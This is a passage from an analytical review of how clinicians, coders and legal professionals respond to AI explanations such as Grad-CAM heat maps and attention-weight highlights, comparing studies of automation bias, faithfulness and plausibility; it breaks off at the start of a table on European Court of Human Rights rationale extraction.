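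In this study, clinicians were about 14 points more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, compared with 37 to 60 points in the mammogram study. One likely reason for the smaller gap is that these clinicians had a whole case to reason from, so they could weigh the AI's answer against evidence such as a fever or a blood test.

Jabbour's participants weren't radiologists, and might not have recognized a misplaced patch on a heat map. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) tested 92 radiologists, who should have been able to. Each graded both breasts on 15 mammograms with AI suggestions, which were wrong by one or two grades for 8 of the 30 breasts. One group got only the suggestions. A second could also open a heat map, and a third could open the map and a bar chart of features, such as the shape and margin of a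 lump, that had supposedly influenced the AI.

The radiologists graded 78% of breasts correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. The three groups didn't differ significantly in their errors. The radiologists opened the heat map in 83% of the cases that had one, most often before they looked at the suggestion. They looked at the bar chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases.

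Two features of this experiment limit what it can show about heat maps. First, a senior radiologist, not a model, drew the maps by hand, colouring the area most likely to look diseased, so they couldn't reveal a model's bad grounds. Second, the 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions in total, but they were spread over seven groups, and only three of those groups compare the displays. Each of the three had about 13 people if the split was even, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The other four groups tested whether a video praising or criticising AI would change how far people relied on it, and it made no significant difference.

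The same data show why making doctors more sceptical isn't enough. When the radiologists disagreed with the AI, their own grade was wrong 70% of the time. More disagreement would have helped only if they had disagreed specifically with the wrong suggestions. Radiologists who reached the right grade despite a wrong suggestion took 89 seconds on average, compared with 79 for all cases. Catching errors may take longer, although those cases may also have been harder.

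A third experiment, reported in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), used real Grad-CAM maps. The researchers call their display an attention map, although it came from a convolutional network. The model had done well on its laboratory test images but got only 12 of the 21 hospital examinations right. Ninety-four radiographers (the staff who take X-rays), 54 of them students, judged X-rays of arms and hands without AI help, then with the heat map, then with the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. The AI's feedback generally improved their accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong. It also didn't help the students with X-rays that showed an injury.

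### Boxes and quick agreement

Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues compared two ways of explaining the same AI advice. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays. They looked at each X-ray without help before seeing advice from a simulated AI, which was right three times out of four. The advice came with either a box around the suspicious area (a local explanation) or similar X-rays from earlier patients (a global explanation).

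When the AI's advice was right, the physicians diagnosed 92.8% of cases correctly with boxes and 85.3% with similar X-rays. When the advice was wrong, they diagnosed 23.6% and 26.1% correctly, respectively, and the researchers found no evidence of a real difference between the two displays.

By the formula above, the boxes have an overall advantage of 0.75 × 7.5 − 0.25 × 2.5 = 5 points. They would keep an average advantage until the AI was wrong in 75% of cases. A hospital that wanted only the best average accuracy would be right to choose the boxes, but they would not protect it against the AI's errors.

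The researchers also measured "reliance without verification", which they call simple trust. It is roughly how quickly a physician follows or departs from the advice. Boxes raised simple trust whether the advice was right or wrong. A box directs the physician to one area, and if that area is cloudy, the physician has found what they were led to expect and nothing prompts them to check the rest of the lung.

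When the AI's advice was correct, the boxes helped physicians who were not experts at the task if the AI reported high confidence, and helped experts if it reported low confidence. Similarly, in an earlier study by Gaube's group, non-radiologists' readings improved significantly with annotated advice, while radiologists' readings improved only slightly, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*.

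Prinster and colleagues did not test advice without an explanation, so their experiment can't show whether a box is better or worse than a label alone. A box also marks a more definite area than a blurred patch of colour, so heat maps may speed up agreement less.

### The experiment in which heat maps helped

Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues reported in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (*European Radiology*, May 2026) that Grad-CAM heat maps roughly halved two kinds of error. Six breast radiologists at one centre in Milan, two each with low, medium and high experience, read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They worked first unaided, then with AI advice, and finally with AI advice and heat maps. The researchers made 30% of the AI's grades wrong but plausible by shifting them one category, and didn't tell the radiologists.

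AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* gives the results for the altered cases. In half of these readings, the radiologist saw the advice before deciding, and following it counted as automation bias. In the other half, the radiologist saw the advice after a first reading, and changing a correct grade to match it counted as anchoring bias.

| Radiologists who followed the altered grade | AI advice only | Advice and heat map |
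|---|---|---|
| Advice shown before their decision | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Advice shown after a first reading | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The least experienced pair gained most, going from 41.7% to 20.0% when the advice came first. The radiologists had not become suspicious of everything, since their accuracy on the unaltered cases was 86.2% unaided and 90.1% with the AI and the maps. A useful explanation should produce this pattern. The study also has strengths, since the readers were specialists, the maps came from a working model, and each radiologist served as their own comparison.

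The maps may not have caused all of the improvement. All the radiologists read in the same order, so the heat maps always came at the third reading, after they had graded the same mammograms twice. A month is long enough to forget most of the images, but radiologists may still recognise a striking one, and an opinion they have already reached twice is harder to change.

The radiologists had also spent a whole round with an AI that was wrong 30% of the time. People can sense that an AI is unreliable without being told. In Rainey and colleagues' experiment, participants' trust in the AI fell over about 15 minutes, even though they were not shown the correct answers during the test. Radiologists who trusted the advice less by the third round would have followed it less, with or without a heat map.

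Growing distrust can't easily explain why the clinicians did so well on the unaltered cases, because distrust would have made them lose some of the benefit of good advice. Familiarity with the images can explain both results. The researchers could have distinguished between these explanations by randomising the order of the readings, or by adding a fourth reading with advice and no maps.

The maps are another problem, because Grad-CAM draws a map for a score the model has computed, and the model never computed the altered grades. If the researchers left the original maps in place, the radiologists saw maps for different grades. Suppose the model graded a lump as suspicious and the researchers changed the grade to "probably benign". The radiologist would see a red patch on the lump next to a reassuring grade, which would be a good reason to look again. When a model makes its own mistake, the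 radiologist gets no such warning, because the map and the wrong grade come from the same calculation.

The 36.1% is also partly a measure of ordinary disagreement. Radiologists often differ by one grade on the same mammogram, so some of those who "followed" an altered grade would have chosen it anyway. This disagreement affects both columns of the table, so it can't explain the fall on its own, but it makes the size of the bias hard to know.

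The sample is also small. Six people produced the 180 readings in each cell, and the figures for the least experienced group, 25 and 12 of 60 readings, come from two radiologists. The size of the effect is uncertain. In the raw counts, the odds of following the altered grade were 65/115 = 0.57 without maps and 32/148 = 0.22 with them, a ratio of 0.38. The team's statistical model, which adjusts for other factors, estimates a weaker effect, with a ratio of 0.56 and an interval from 0.44 to 0.71.

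Pesapane and colleagues treat the experiment as a demonstration that such biases can be reduced, not as an estimate of how common they are in screening. Half of their mammograms showed cancer, far more than in a screening clinic. OC Academy's *How Explainable AI Protects Radiologists from Costly Bias* (2026), published a day after the paper, was less careful. It called the paper a "landmark study" and told Indian doctors that heat maps let a radiologist quickly spot an algorithm that focuses on healthy tissue.

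### Maps that give the error away

Much of the disagreement between these experiments may come from what the maps showed when the AI was wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly with 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays: 20 with the AI's advice alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM map, 20 with a written explanation, and 20 with both. Each person saw the four conditions in random order, which avoids the problem in the Milan study. The advice was right in 70% of cases. Participants who scored in the top fifth got double pay, which gave everyone a reason to think carefully.

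Beforehand, three radiologists had rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much of its content was medically correct. Faithfulness did not count, so a faithful map of a model that relies on a corner of the picture would get a low rating. The researchers split the explanations at the median rating and combined this with whether the AI was right:

| | Low-rated explanation | High-rated explanation |
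|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | Revealing | Misleading |
| AI right | Confusing | Convincing |

Averaged over all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly, but differences appeared when the researchers separated the kinds of explanation. When the quality of the heat map didn't match the AI's answer (the misleading and confusing cases), participants did 4.9 points worse than with no explanation. Bad maps for wrong answers helped people notice the error. A null result on average can therefore hide gains and losses of similar size. If maps kept 5 doctors in 100 from an error when they were revealing and misled 5 in 100 when they were plausible, and the AI's errors were split evenly between the two, an experiment would find no average effect.

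The experiments fit reasonably well with the idea that a heat map protects doctors from wrong AI advice only if they can see the error in the map. Rezazade Mehrizi's radiologists saw maps that another radiologist had drawn to look sensible, so few of the maps could reveal an error. Jabbour's clinicians may have lacked the training to recognise when a map highlighted the wrong area. Pesapane's radiologists had that training, and if the maps stayed the same while the grades changed, the maps also clashed with the wrong advice more often than real ones would.

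If expertise determined who benefits from the maps, the most experienced of Pesapane's radiologists should have gained the most, but the least experienced did. However, the least experienced had followed the wrong advice most often to begin with, so they had more room to improve, and they were still breast radiologists. The explanation fits the data but remains a guess, because nobody has yet compared specialists and non-specialists on the same real errors, with maps from the model that made those errors and a random order of conditions.

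Heat maps in ordinary products may do little to help clinicians catch the AI's errors, because real errors rarely seem to show up in the maps. In Chapagai and colleagues' chest X-ray study, maps for correct and false alarms looked alike. Kayser and colleagues chose their 80 cases so that explanations of every quality would be well represented, which probably made revealing maps more common in their experiment than they would be in a clinic.

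The written explanations did more harm than the maps. When the AI was wrong, participants with text alone were 6.2 points less accurate than those with a heat map alone and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. When a wrong answer came with text of above-median quality, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they had no explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the same worry that generative AI's fluent language may convey more confidence than its output deserves. The map seems to have limited the harm from the text. When explanation quality matched the AI's correctness, participants with both were 4.5 points more accurate than those with the map alone and 7.1 points more accurate than those with text alone.

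Unlike the boxes, the heat maps didn't make people faster. Decisions took 36.0 seconds with no explanation, 39.6 with a heat map and 43.1 with both a heat map and boxes.

### Rated trust and measured decisions

Kayser and colleagues would have chosen the wrong display if they had relied on participants' opinions. Participants ranked the model with written explanations first, even though text alone made them most likely to accept errors. They ranked the model with heat maps last, slightly below the one with no explanation, and judged it 17% less accurate than the text model, although all four models used the same classifier.

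Most research on explanations in medical imaging relies at least partly on clinicians' opinions. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which a total of 861 clinicians evaluated explanations, with a median of 10 per study. In 21 of the studies, researchers only had specialists check the maps or asked clinicians what they thought of them, without measuring whether anyone's decisions changed.

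Clinicians mostly like the displays. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it explicitly, and clinicians found the explanations useful in 20 of 22. In one exception, ten radiologists rated heat maps on prostate MRI scans poorly and trusted the AI less because the maps marked the wrong places. If the maps were that inaccurate, the radiologists were sensible to lose trust, but a tally of trust counts this as a negative result.

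Diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies, but some of that improvement came from the AI's advice rather than the explanation. In one of the better studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, first alone, then with the AI's prediction, then with a gradient heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% with the heat map. Ud Din and colleagues list this study among the gains, but note elsewhere that the last increase, the only one that tests the map, was not statistically significant. Of the decisions that the neurosurgeons changed because of the explanation, 31% changed for the worse. The conditions came in a fixed order, as in Milan, yet the third reading barely improved overall accuracy.

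Only six of the 51 studies tested safety explicitly, for instance by including cases that the AI was sure to get wrong. Two had favourable results, two had unfavourable results, one had mixed results and one found no effect. Together they included 86 clinicians, fewer than a fifth of the number in Jabbour's trial. In one of the unfavourable studies, ten clinicians followed the AI in 86% of cases, even though some of its answers were deliberately wrong. In the other, 28 clinicians became less accurate as the researchers added more explanation to the AI's breast cancer advice. The study that found no effect gave colour-coded heat maps to 16 orthopaedists.

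Heat maps can raise doctors' trust in an AI without making its use safer. A trust questionnaire measures one overall impression, but using an AI well requires trusting some answers more than others. If a heat map makes a doctor 5 percentage points more likely to agree with every answer, both trust and the number of accepted errors go up. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* warns trainees that a heat map can make a wrong assessment more convincing and advises them to treat it as a prompt to look again.

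The review also has gaps. Its largest study had 118 participants, so the trials by Jabbour (457 participants) and Prinster (220) can't be among the 51, and its search ended in November 2025, before the Milan study appeared. The reviewers cite Rezazade Mehrizi's experiment as supporting evidence but left it out of the main count because its maps were drawn by hand. They rated only 8 of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. Including the larger experiments would probably make the evidence on heat maps look somewhat worse, and including the Milan study would make it look better.

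Only two of the 51 studies used actual attention maps. Across all the studies, researchers used 33 different methods a total of 101 times, and gradient-based methods account for 45 of those uses, including 20 of Grad-CAM. Neither of the two attention map studies is among the six that explicitly tested safety, so researchers can only infer what doctors do with an attention map when the AI is wrong. The inference is fairly safe for how doctors behave, but less safe for how often the map reveals an error, because that depends on how the software made the map.

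Both favourable safety results came from displays designed to make doctors compare things. In one, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis side by side, and their trust matched the AI's reliability more closely. In the other, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of an overlay on the image, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, with specialists gaining most. In Prinster's study, similar X-rays did not help physicians who were given wrong advice, so past cases alone are not a reliable remedy. The difference may be whether the display also gives the doctor an answer to agree with.

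## Highlighted words in clinical notes and patient records

Attention maps are rare in studies of how clinicians use AI on medical images, but in research on hospital text most explanations come directly from attention weights. These explanations are mainly used in medical coding. When a patient goes home, a coder reads the discharge summary (the doctors' written account of the stay) and assigns codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), such as I10 for high blood pressure. The ninth edition has more than 15,000 codes, and the American versions of the tenth have over 140,000. Mistakes cost money because the codes also set the hospital's payment (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025, *The Anatomy of Evidence*).

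A medical coding program suggests codes and can highlight words in the note as support for each one. The coder can then check a code without rereading the whole note. This saves time, but a coder in a hurry may read only the highlights.

### One code, step by step

Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) described an early program of this kind, CAML, in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*. They trained it on 47,724 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital's intensive care units. A typical summary had about 1,500 words and 16 codes.

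To estimate the probability that code 428.20 (systolic heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly) applies to a note, CAML slides a ten-word window along the note and turns each stretch into a list of numbers. It has learned a separate query for each of its 8,922 codes, and it uses the one for 428.20 to weight the stretches. It then calculates the probability from the weighted sum. As evidence, it shows the four-word phrase with the largest weight, plus five words on either side.

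In one of the paper's examples, the evidence for 428.20 begins "no mitral valve prolapse" and then describes a leaking heart valve. A leaking valve can accompany heart failure, but it isn't the diagnosis, and the physician who rated the evidence did not find it informative. Logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up a score for each word, picked a passage containing "systolic dysfunction", which the physician rated highly informative.

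### What doctors and coders thought of the evidence

The same physician rated evidence from four methods for 100 predicted codes:

| Method | Informative | Of these, highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention weights | 46 | 22 |
| Word match with the code's official title | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| A similar network without attention | 36 | 13 |

The word match finds the phrase in the note that most resembles the code's title. It had no part in CAML's predictions, yet the physician rated its evidence about as highly as CAML's. The difference of two is too small to be meaningful with one rater and 100 codes. The ratings therefore measure plausibility and can't show that the attention weights are faithful. The word match had a slight advantage, because the comparison left out codes whose titles shared no words with the note (about 12% of cases in the full test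 set).

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022) collected far more ratings for *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans*. They showed two groups the attention-based evidence for 3,813 predicted codes. Six certified coders found 62% of the passages informative, while two people with no coding experience found 80% informative. The lay raters probably accepted passages that only sounded related. Two of the four researchers worked at AKASA, a company interested in using such software, but the result doesn't favor the software, since the certified coders rejected more than a third of its evidence.

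One sample question from the study shows how generous this kind of rating can be. The code was for tooth decay, and the passages from both methods mentioned dental extractions, but only in the five-word margins. The four top-scoring words were about a heart catheter in one passage and abdominal surgery in the other. A rater who called either passage informative would have been approving words that the method had not picked.

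In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) tried to produce explanations with both properties. They trained simple linear models to imitate the outputs of DR-CAML, a variant of CAML, and took the evidence for its predictions from the imitators. The imitators' outputs had a correlation of 0.79 with DR-CAML's. That is a fairly good match but a weak test of faithfulness, because Wiegreffe and Pinter had already shown with their rival models that a model can copy another's answers while weighting different words.

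The plausibility result is weaker still. No physician took part, so the researchers trained a classifier to predict the ratings Mullenbach's physician would have given, and it was right 67% of the time. It classified 65 of 99 passages from the imitators as informative, and 48 from DR-CAML. Once the researchers allowed for the classifier's uncertainty, the ranges overlapped, at 39 to 59 for the imitators and 34 to 52 for DR-CAML. The records of the original ratings also no longer showed which method had produced which passage, and the researchers' best reconstruction gave CAML 54 informative passages instead of 46.

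### Attention compared with marked evidence

Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) tested faithfulness and plausibility separately in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*. They compared CAML with its successors LAAT, which reads the note with a BiLSTM, and PLM-ICD, which uses a transformer trained on medical text.

To test faithfulness, they ran each model on only the tokens with the largest weights, and then on the note without them. With 200 tokens, or 11% to 16% of a note, PLM-ICD's precision (the share of its top suggestions that were right) fell by 10% for the 50 most common codes and by 25% for the full set, so the tokens with the largest weights contain much of the information the model uses. Removing them hurt LAAT most and PLM-ICD less, probably because PLM-ICD could find the same information elsewhere in the note. But 200 tokens per code is a lot for a coder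 to read, and for a note with 15 codes the highlights could add up to more text than the note itself.

For plausibility, an annotator with a medical degree marked every passage that supported each code in 150 notes from a newer collection, MIMIC-IV. Li and colleagues then measured the overlap, as an F1 score in percent, between the marked words and those each method chose:

| Source of the evidence | Overlap with the annotator |
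|---|---|
| CAML, top 200 tokens | 3.1 |
| PLM-ICD, top 200 tokens | 4.3 |
| LAAT, top 200 tokens | 5.0 |
| LLaMA-3.3, a language model | 27.8 |
| Gemini 2-Flash, a language model | 30.1 |
| A second annotator (13 notes) | 53.3 |

The attention scores are very low, partly because the method has to choose far more tokens than the annotator marked. The annotator marked about 36 passages of 5.4 tokens per note, or roughly 13 tokens per code. A method that has to choose 200 tokens for a code can score at most about 2 × 13 / (200 + 13) = 12%, even if it finds every marked word. With 50 tokens the limit rises to about 40%. In that test, on the 50 most common codes, PLM-ICD scored between 8% and 10% and Gemini scored 29%. Attention therefore does worse than the language model, but the gap is smaller than it looks in the table.

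The human marks can also be wrong. For the code meaning long-term use of anticoagulants, the annotator's evidence included aspirin and Plavix, which are antiplatelet drugs and have their own codes. When the researchers put these passages into Gemini's instructions as examples, its overlap with the annotator's marks for that code rose from 35.8% to 45.8%. Some of that gain may come from copying the annotator's mistakes.

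Beckh and colleagues reported a much more favorable result. They used *MDACE* (2023), a set of hospital records in which professional coders marked the evidence for each code, and a method that multiplies attention weights by gradients. Their best model highlighted at least one of the coders' words in about 80% of cases. This test is far easier than F1, since one correct word is enough however many wrong ones surround it, but it is closer to what a coder needs if the highlight only has to lead them to the right paragraph. Both results can be true, because highlights can point to the right place without summarizing the evidence well.

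The extra highlights that Beckh and colleagues found were often repeats, such as "hypertension" in four places. Others were drugs, such as an antiviral for shingles, or illnesses that tend to occur with the coded one, such as "anxiety" for a depression code. A drug given after a diagnosis can't be a reason for that diagnosis, but the model may well have used it.

### Evidence from a second model

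If a manufacturer used a language model to choose the highlights because of its better scores, they would show why a code could be right, but not why the coding model suggested it. Gemini did not predict the codes in this test. Li and colleagues gave it a note and a code and asked for the passages related to that code. The instructions also gave it no explicit way to reply that the note contained no evidence, so with a wrong code it might still return the most suitable-looking passage. The study did not test this, and a coder would need to know the answer before trusting such a display.

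Li and colleagues also built a model that assigns a code only when it has labelled some stretch of text with that code, so the highlight is the actual basis of the prediction. The overlap between its highlights and the annotator's was 21.8%, compared with 8.1% for PLM-ICD on the same notes. But accuracy on rare codes fell. The F1 score averaged over codes, which weights rare and common codes equally, dropped from 61.1% to 53.5%, while the score pooled over all predictions barely changed (68.2% to 67.8%).

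### Relevant words for wrong diagnoses

On MIMIC-III, 78% of PLM-ICD's eight most confident suggestions per note are right, so the coder has to catch almost two wrong ones per note on average. Studies of highlighting rarely look at these wrong suggestions. Beckh and colleagues did not evaluate the evidence for wrongly predicted codes because the coders had marked no evidence for them. They recommend that researchers at least report how many codes were wrongly predicted.

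van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2022) did look, in *This Patient Looks Like That Patient*. Their model reads the note written at admission, predicts the diagnoses the patient will have at discharge, highlights words by attention weight, and shows a similar earlier patient. Two doctors judged the highlights for 203 diagnoses in 20 notes. They found the words mostly relevant for 78 of 88 correct predictions, and also for 50 of 71 wrong ones.

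Overall, 45% of the model's positive predictions were wrong. The error rate was 39% when the highlights were mostly relevant, so a sensible-looking highlight should reassure a doctor only slightly. It was 68% for the other 31 predictions, so a poor highlight is a useful warning, and it would have flagged 21 of the 71 errors. The numbers are small, and some "wrong" predictions were reasonable, since a highlighted risk factor such as obesity is relevant to diabetes even if the patient turns out not to have the disease.

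### A disease the patient doesn't have

Clinical notes mention many diseases that the patient does not have, including ones the doctor looked for and did not find, ones that relatives had, and ones the patient had years ago. A display that highlights single words can leave out the context that shows this. Suppose a note says that the patient's mother died of breast cancer, and the program highlights only "breast cancer" and suggests the code for that disease. ICD has a separate code for a family history of breast cancer, but a coder who reads only the highlight would record that the patient has the disease.

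The studies include passages that could mislead a reader. The text CAML selected as evidence for heart failure began with "no". Word matching for the same code picked a sentence reporting that a "systolic pressure is normal". Van Aken and colleagues' admission notes include family history, which contains real risk factors but also names other people's diseases. Wood-Doughty and colleagues found that one of the rated passages could have come from any of three discharge summaries, because hospital records repeat blocks of text. A coder who sees such a passage can't tell whether it describes this stay or an earlier one.

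A similar problem arises with past smoking. In one note that Beckh and colleagues discuss, professional coders marked only "in the distant past" as evidence for a history of smoking, which means nothing without the word "smoked". A highlight on "smoked" alone would fit a current smoker just as well, and current smokers get a different code.

A model may highlight "pneumonia" in "no pneumonia" even if it handles the negation correctly. CAML's ten-word window would often include the "no", and the model may have counted the passage against the code. Attention weights are never negative, so the coder can't tell whether a highlighted passage counted for or against the code. A developer can find out by editing the note. If changing "no pneumonia" to "pneumonia" leaves the probability of pneumonia the same, the model is ignoring the negation. Changing "mother" to "patient" similarly tests whether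 the model treats a relative's illness as the patient's. Nobody seems to have counted how often highlights fall on negated, copied or family mentions. Displays could make these errors easier to spot by highlighting the whole sentence and showing its section heading and the date it first appeared in the record.

### Weights over a patient's visits

Much of a patient's record is a list of visits, each with codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) applied attention to these lists to predict who would develop heart failure, using 18 months of records from 3,884 patients who developed it and 28,903 who did not. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, RETAIN scored 0.87, the same as an ordinary recurrent network (one that reads the visits in sequence), while logistic regression scored 0.79.

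RETAIN computes one weight for each visit and a second set of weights for the features within it. Choi and colleagues warned that the visit weight alone shows which visit was influential "but not why". They therefore calculated a contribution for every code:

contribution of a code = visit weight × effect of the code within that visit

Suppose the latest visit has a weight of 0.7 and contains a valve disease with an effect of +1.2 and a heart drug with an effect of −0.9. Multiplied by the weight, these contribute +0.84 and −0.63, for a total of +0.21. An earlier visit with a weight of 0.3 contains a single code for narrowed arteries, with an effect of +2.0, and contributes +0.60. A display of visit weights would point the doctor to the latest visit, although the earlier one raised the predicted risk almost three times as much.

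Even these contributions do not show what would happen if a code were missing. The formula holds all the weights fixed, but RETAIN computes them from the whole history, so one code can change the weight of another. In Choi and colleagues' own example, they added two heart drugs to a patient's record. The drugs made negative contributions, the contributions of the patient's valve disease and irregular heartbeat shrank, and the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 21.7%. This shows only how the model responds to drug codes, though Choi and colleagues took it as a sign that proper medication can lower the risk.

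RETAIN stands for "reverse time attention", because the model reads the newest visit first, as a doctor might. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention* (2020), which adapted RETAIN to forecast blood sugar in people with diabetes, found no benefit from the reversed order. Choi and colleagues demonstrated the display on a single patient and did not test it with doctors. In that example, the model rightly gave little importance to the patient's earlier skin problems.

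### Coders at work

Some vendors sell medical coding software with highlights. Digital Scientists, for example, advertises an assistant with "evidence highlighting" of passages that support each suggested code. The company does not say in its description whether the passages come from attention weights, a language model or word matching, and these methods deserve different amounts of trust.

The best trial of a coding assistant, Chomutare et al. (2025), tested a tool called Easy-ICD by randomising the order in which participants in Norway and Sweden coded notes with and without it. According to the trial's preprint, *Artificial intelligence to improve clinical coding practice in Scandinavia* (2024), the tool cut the median coding time for long notes by 46% and made no significant difference for short ones. The trial compared the whole tool with no tool, so it can't show what any highlighting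 would add. Kim and colleagues say they did not study coders working with their system.

Apparently no one has published an experiment that gives coders right and wrong suggestions, with and without highlights, and counts the errors they let through. Such an experiment would need the same four accuracy figures as the studies of doctors, plus the time per note. It would also have to count the codes that the program failed to suggest, because these have no highlights and a coder who reads only highlighted passages is likely to miss them. The wrong suggestions should be the program's own mistakes, shown with the highlights it produced for them. One group should get highlights from a simple word match with the code's title. If those coders catch as many errors as the group with attention highlights, the benefit comes from finding the right paragraph quickly, and a hospital could get it without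 claiming that the highlights show what the model used.

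## Highlighted passages in legal prediction tools

Legal prediction tools work much like medical coding programs. They read the facts of a case, predict a legal result, and may highlight the passages with the largest attention weights. Besides reaching the right result, lawyers and judges have to name a rule and show that the facts meet it, and highlighting a passage does neither on its own.

### What the tools predict

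Some tools predict whether a state violated someone's human rights. Others predict which sections of a criminal code apply, or whether a court will grant each of a plaintiff's claims.

Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019), in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, trained models on about 11,500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR), which hears complaints against states. One of the models uses attention twice, first to weight the words within each fact separately and then to weight the facts within the case. A program can therefore shade the words and put a coloured bar beside each fact to show these weights.

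In one case, police officers in Kharkiv had beaten a man for several hours. The model put large weights on the facts about the beating and on words such as "concussion" and "bruises". It also put a large weight on the first fact, which seems irrelevant, and on the names of the city and its police station. Chalkidis and colleagues concluded that attention scores are "far from being justifications that legal practitioners could trust".

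The place names worried the researchers because an unbiased model's predictions shouldn't depend on where a complaint comes from. They replaced names and places with neutral tags and retrained the model, and its F1 score barely changed (80.5 to 80.2). So a model can do without the place names, but the original one may still have used them, and a lawyer who saw "Kharkiv" shaded couldn't tell whether it had affected the prediction.

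*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gives each statute its own attention weights, as CAML does for medical codes, but computes each statute's query from the statute's text. The weights therefore depend on how well a sentence matches the wording of the law, and the model shows the sentences with the largest weights as the explanation.

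*LegalHANOpt*, from 2026, presents highlighted text as a way to help users understand why a model made its decision. But *Law is ready for AI, but is AI ready for law?*, in Internet Policy Review, argues that many "explainable" legal models give explanations too thin to be usable.

### What courts and firms use

Most legal prediction exists only in research papers. Medvedeva and McBride (2023) surveyed more than 150 papers on predicting judgments and found that only about 7% really predict court decisions. The input is probably part of the problem. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Legal Judgment Prediction with Multi-Stage Case Representation Learning* that earlier tools read the summary of facts that a judge writes for the verdict. The judge has already picked out the facts that matter, so almost any passage a program highlights in that summary will look relevant.

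American criminal courts use prediction, but mostly as a single risk score for a defendant, with no highlighted text. The best-documented commercial use of legal attention weights is in a summarising program at Thomson Reuters, a legal publisher. The program drafts short summaries of new lawsuits, which the publisher's editors, who are trained lawyers, publish. The publisher's researchers added attention highlights in a separate test application.

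### MSJudge and its user study

Ma and colleagues built MSJudge for what they call the real court setting. It reads the plaintiff's claims and the transcript of the court debate, before any judge has summarised the facts. They trained and tested it on 70,482 Chinese private-lending cases, which averaged 58 utterances and about two claims each. The model predicts whether the court will reject, partially support or support each claim. It also predicts ten facts, such as whether the parties agreed on a loan period or whether a debt belongs to a married couple.

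MSJudge got 86.5% of claims right. Always answering "support" would get about 75%, because courts in these cases fully supported about three quarters of the claims. A version that read the judge's summary instead of the messy debate scored 86.6%, almost the same as MSJudge.

The highlights come from attention weights that link each claim to the utterances in the debate. To update its representation of a claim, the model computes roughly:

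new claim = claim's own text + g × [weighted debate] + (1 − g) × [weighted facts]

g is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes for each claim. The highlights show only the weights inside the first bracket. If g is close to 0, the claim's own text and the predicted facts affect the prediction far more than the highlighted utterances do, and the model uses a different set of attention weights to find those facts in the debate. Removing the link to the debate lowered the F1 score averaged over the three outcomes from 74.8 to 69.1, so the link clearly matters on average, but a judge deciding a single claim doesn't see g.

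Ma and colleagues then tested MSJudge with 12 judges and law students, four from each of three age groups. Half used the tool and half read the transcripts unaided. Everyone decided the same 50 real cases, stating the facts and the judgment on each claim. The tool highlighted key passages and listed the predicted facts, marking a fact as certain if its probability was above 0.7 and as uncertain if it was between 0.45 and 0.55.

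The group with the tool took less additional time as the cases went on and made better decisions, measured by a weighted average of accuracy on facts and on judgments. The paper gives these results only as curves, without a statistical test. With six people in each group, one quick or careful reader could account for much of the difference. The tool supplied predicted facts as well as highlights, so the study can't show which helped.

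The study didn't test separately what happened when the tool was wrong. Mistakes must have come up, because the tool recognised facts from the debate with an average F1 score of about 86%. For couple debt, the score was 96.8 over all cases but 59.7 when both possible answers counted equally, which suggests that the tool often missed the rarer answer. The study didn't report whether the judges and students caught such errors. Unlike a judge at work, the participants could also check the correct answers after every five cases, so they had a chance to learn when to doubt the tool.

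About 12% of the model's errors came from facts that the debate never mentioned and that probably appeared only in the evidence, so a judge could not have caught them from highlights in the transcript. Ma and colleagues suggest letting users correct the predicted facts before the model predicts the judgment, and report that predictions improved significantly when they corrected the facts by hand.

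### Testing the highlights at the Court of Human Rights

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, tested highlights on new data from the European Court of Human Rights. They found that older datasets had labelled many complaints as non-violations although the Court never decided them on their merits. In Chalkidis and colleagues' 2019 dataset, only 382 of the 1,024 test cases labelled "non-violation" were actual non-violations. A model trained on such labels may learn to recognise complaints that fail on procedure, and its highlights would then explain that prediction rather than whether there was a violation.

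The researchers trained a transformer on a balanced set of 3,146 cases, and it reached an F1 score of 0.77. They compared several ways of choosing the passages that explain its predictions. Two of these, MaRC and ISR, are not plain attention. MaRC searches for a mask that keeps the passages the model needs and hides the rest. ISR tries seven scoring methods, including attention, on each case and keeps the passages whose removal changes the model's output most.

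| Test | Random | Attention weights | MaRC | ISR |
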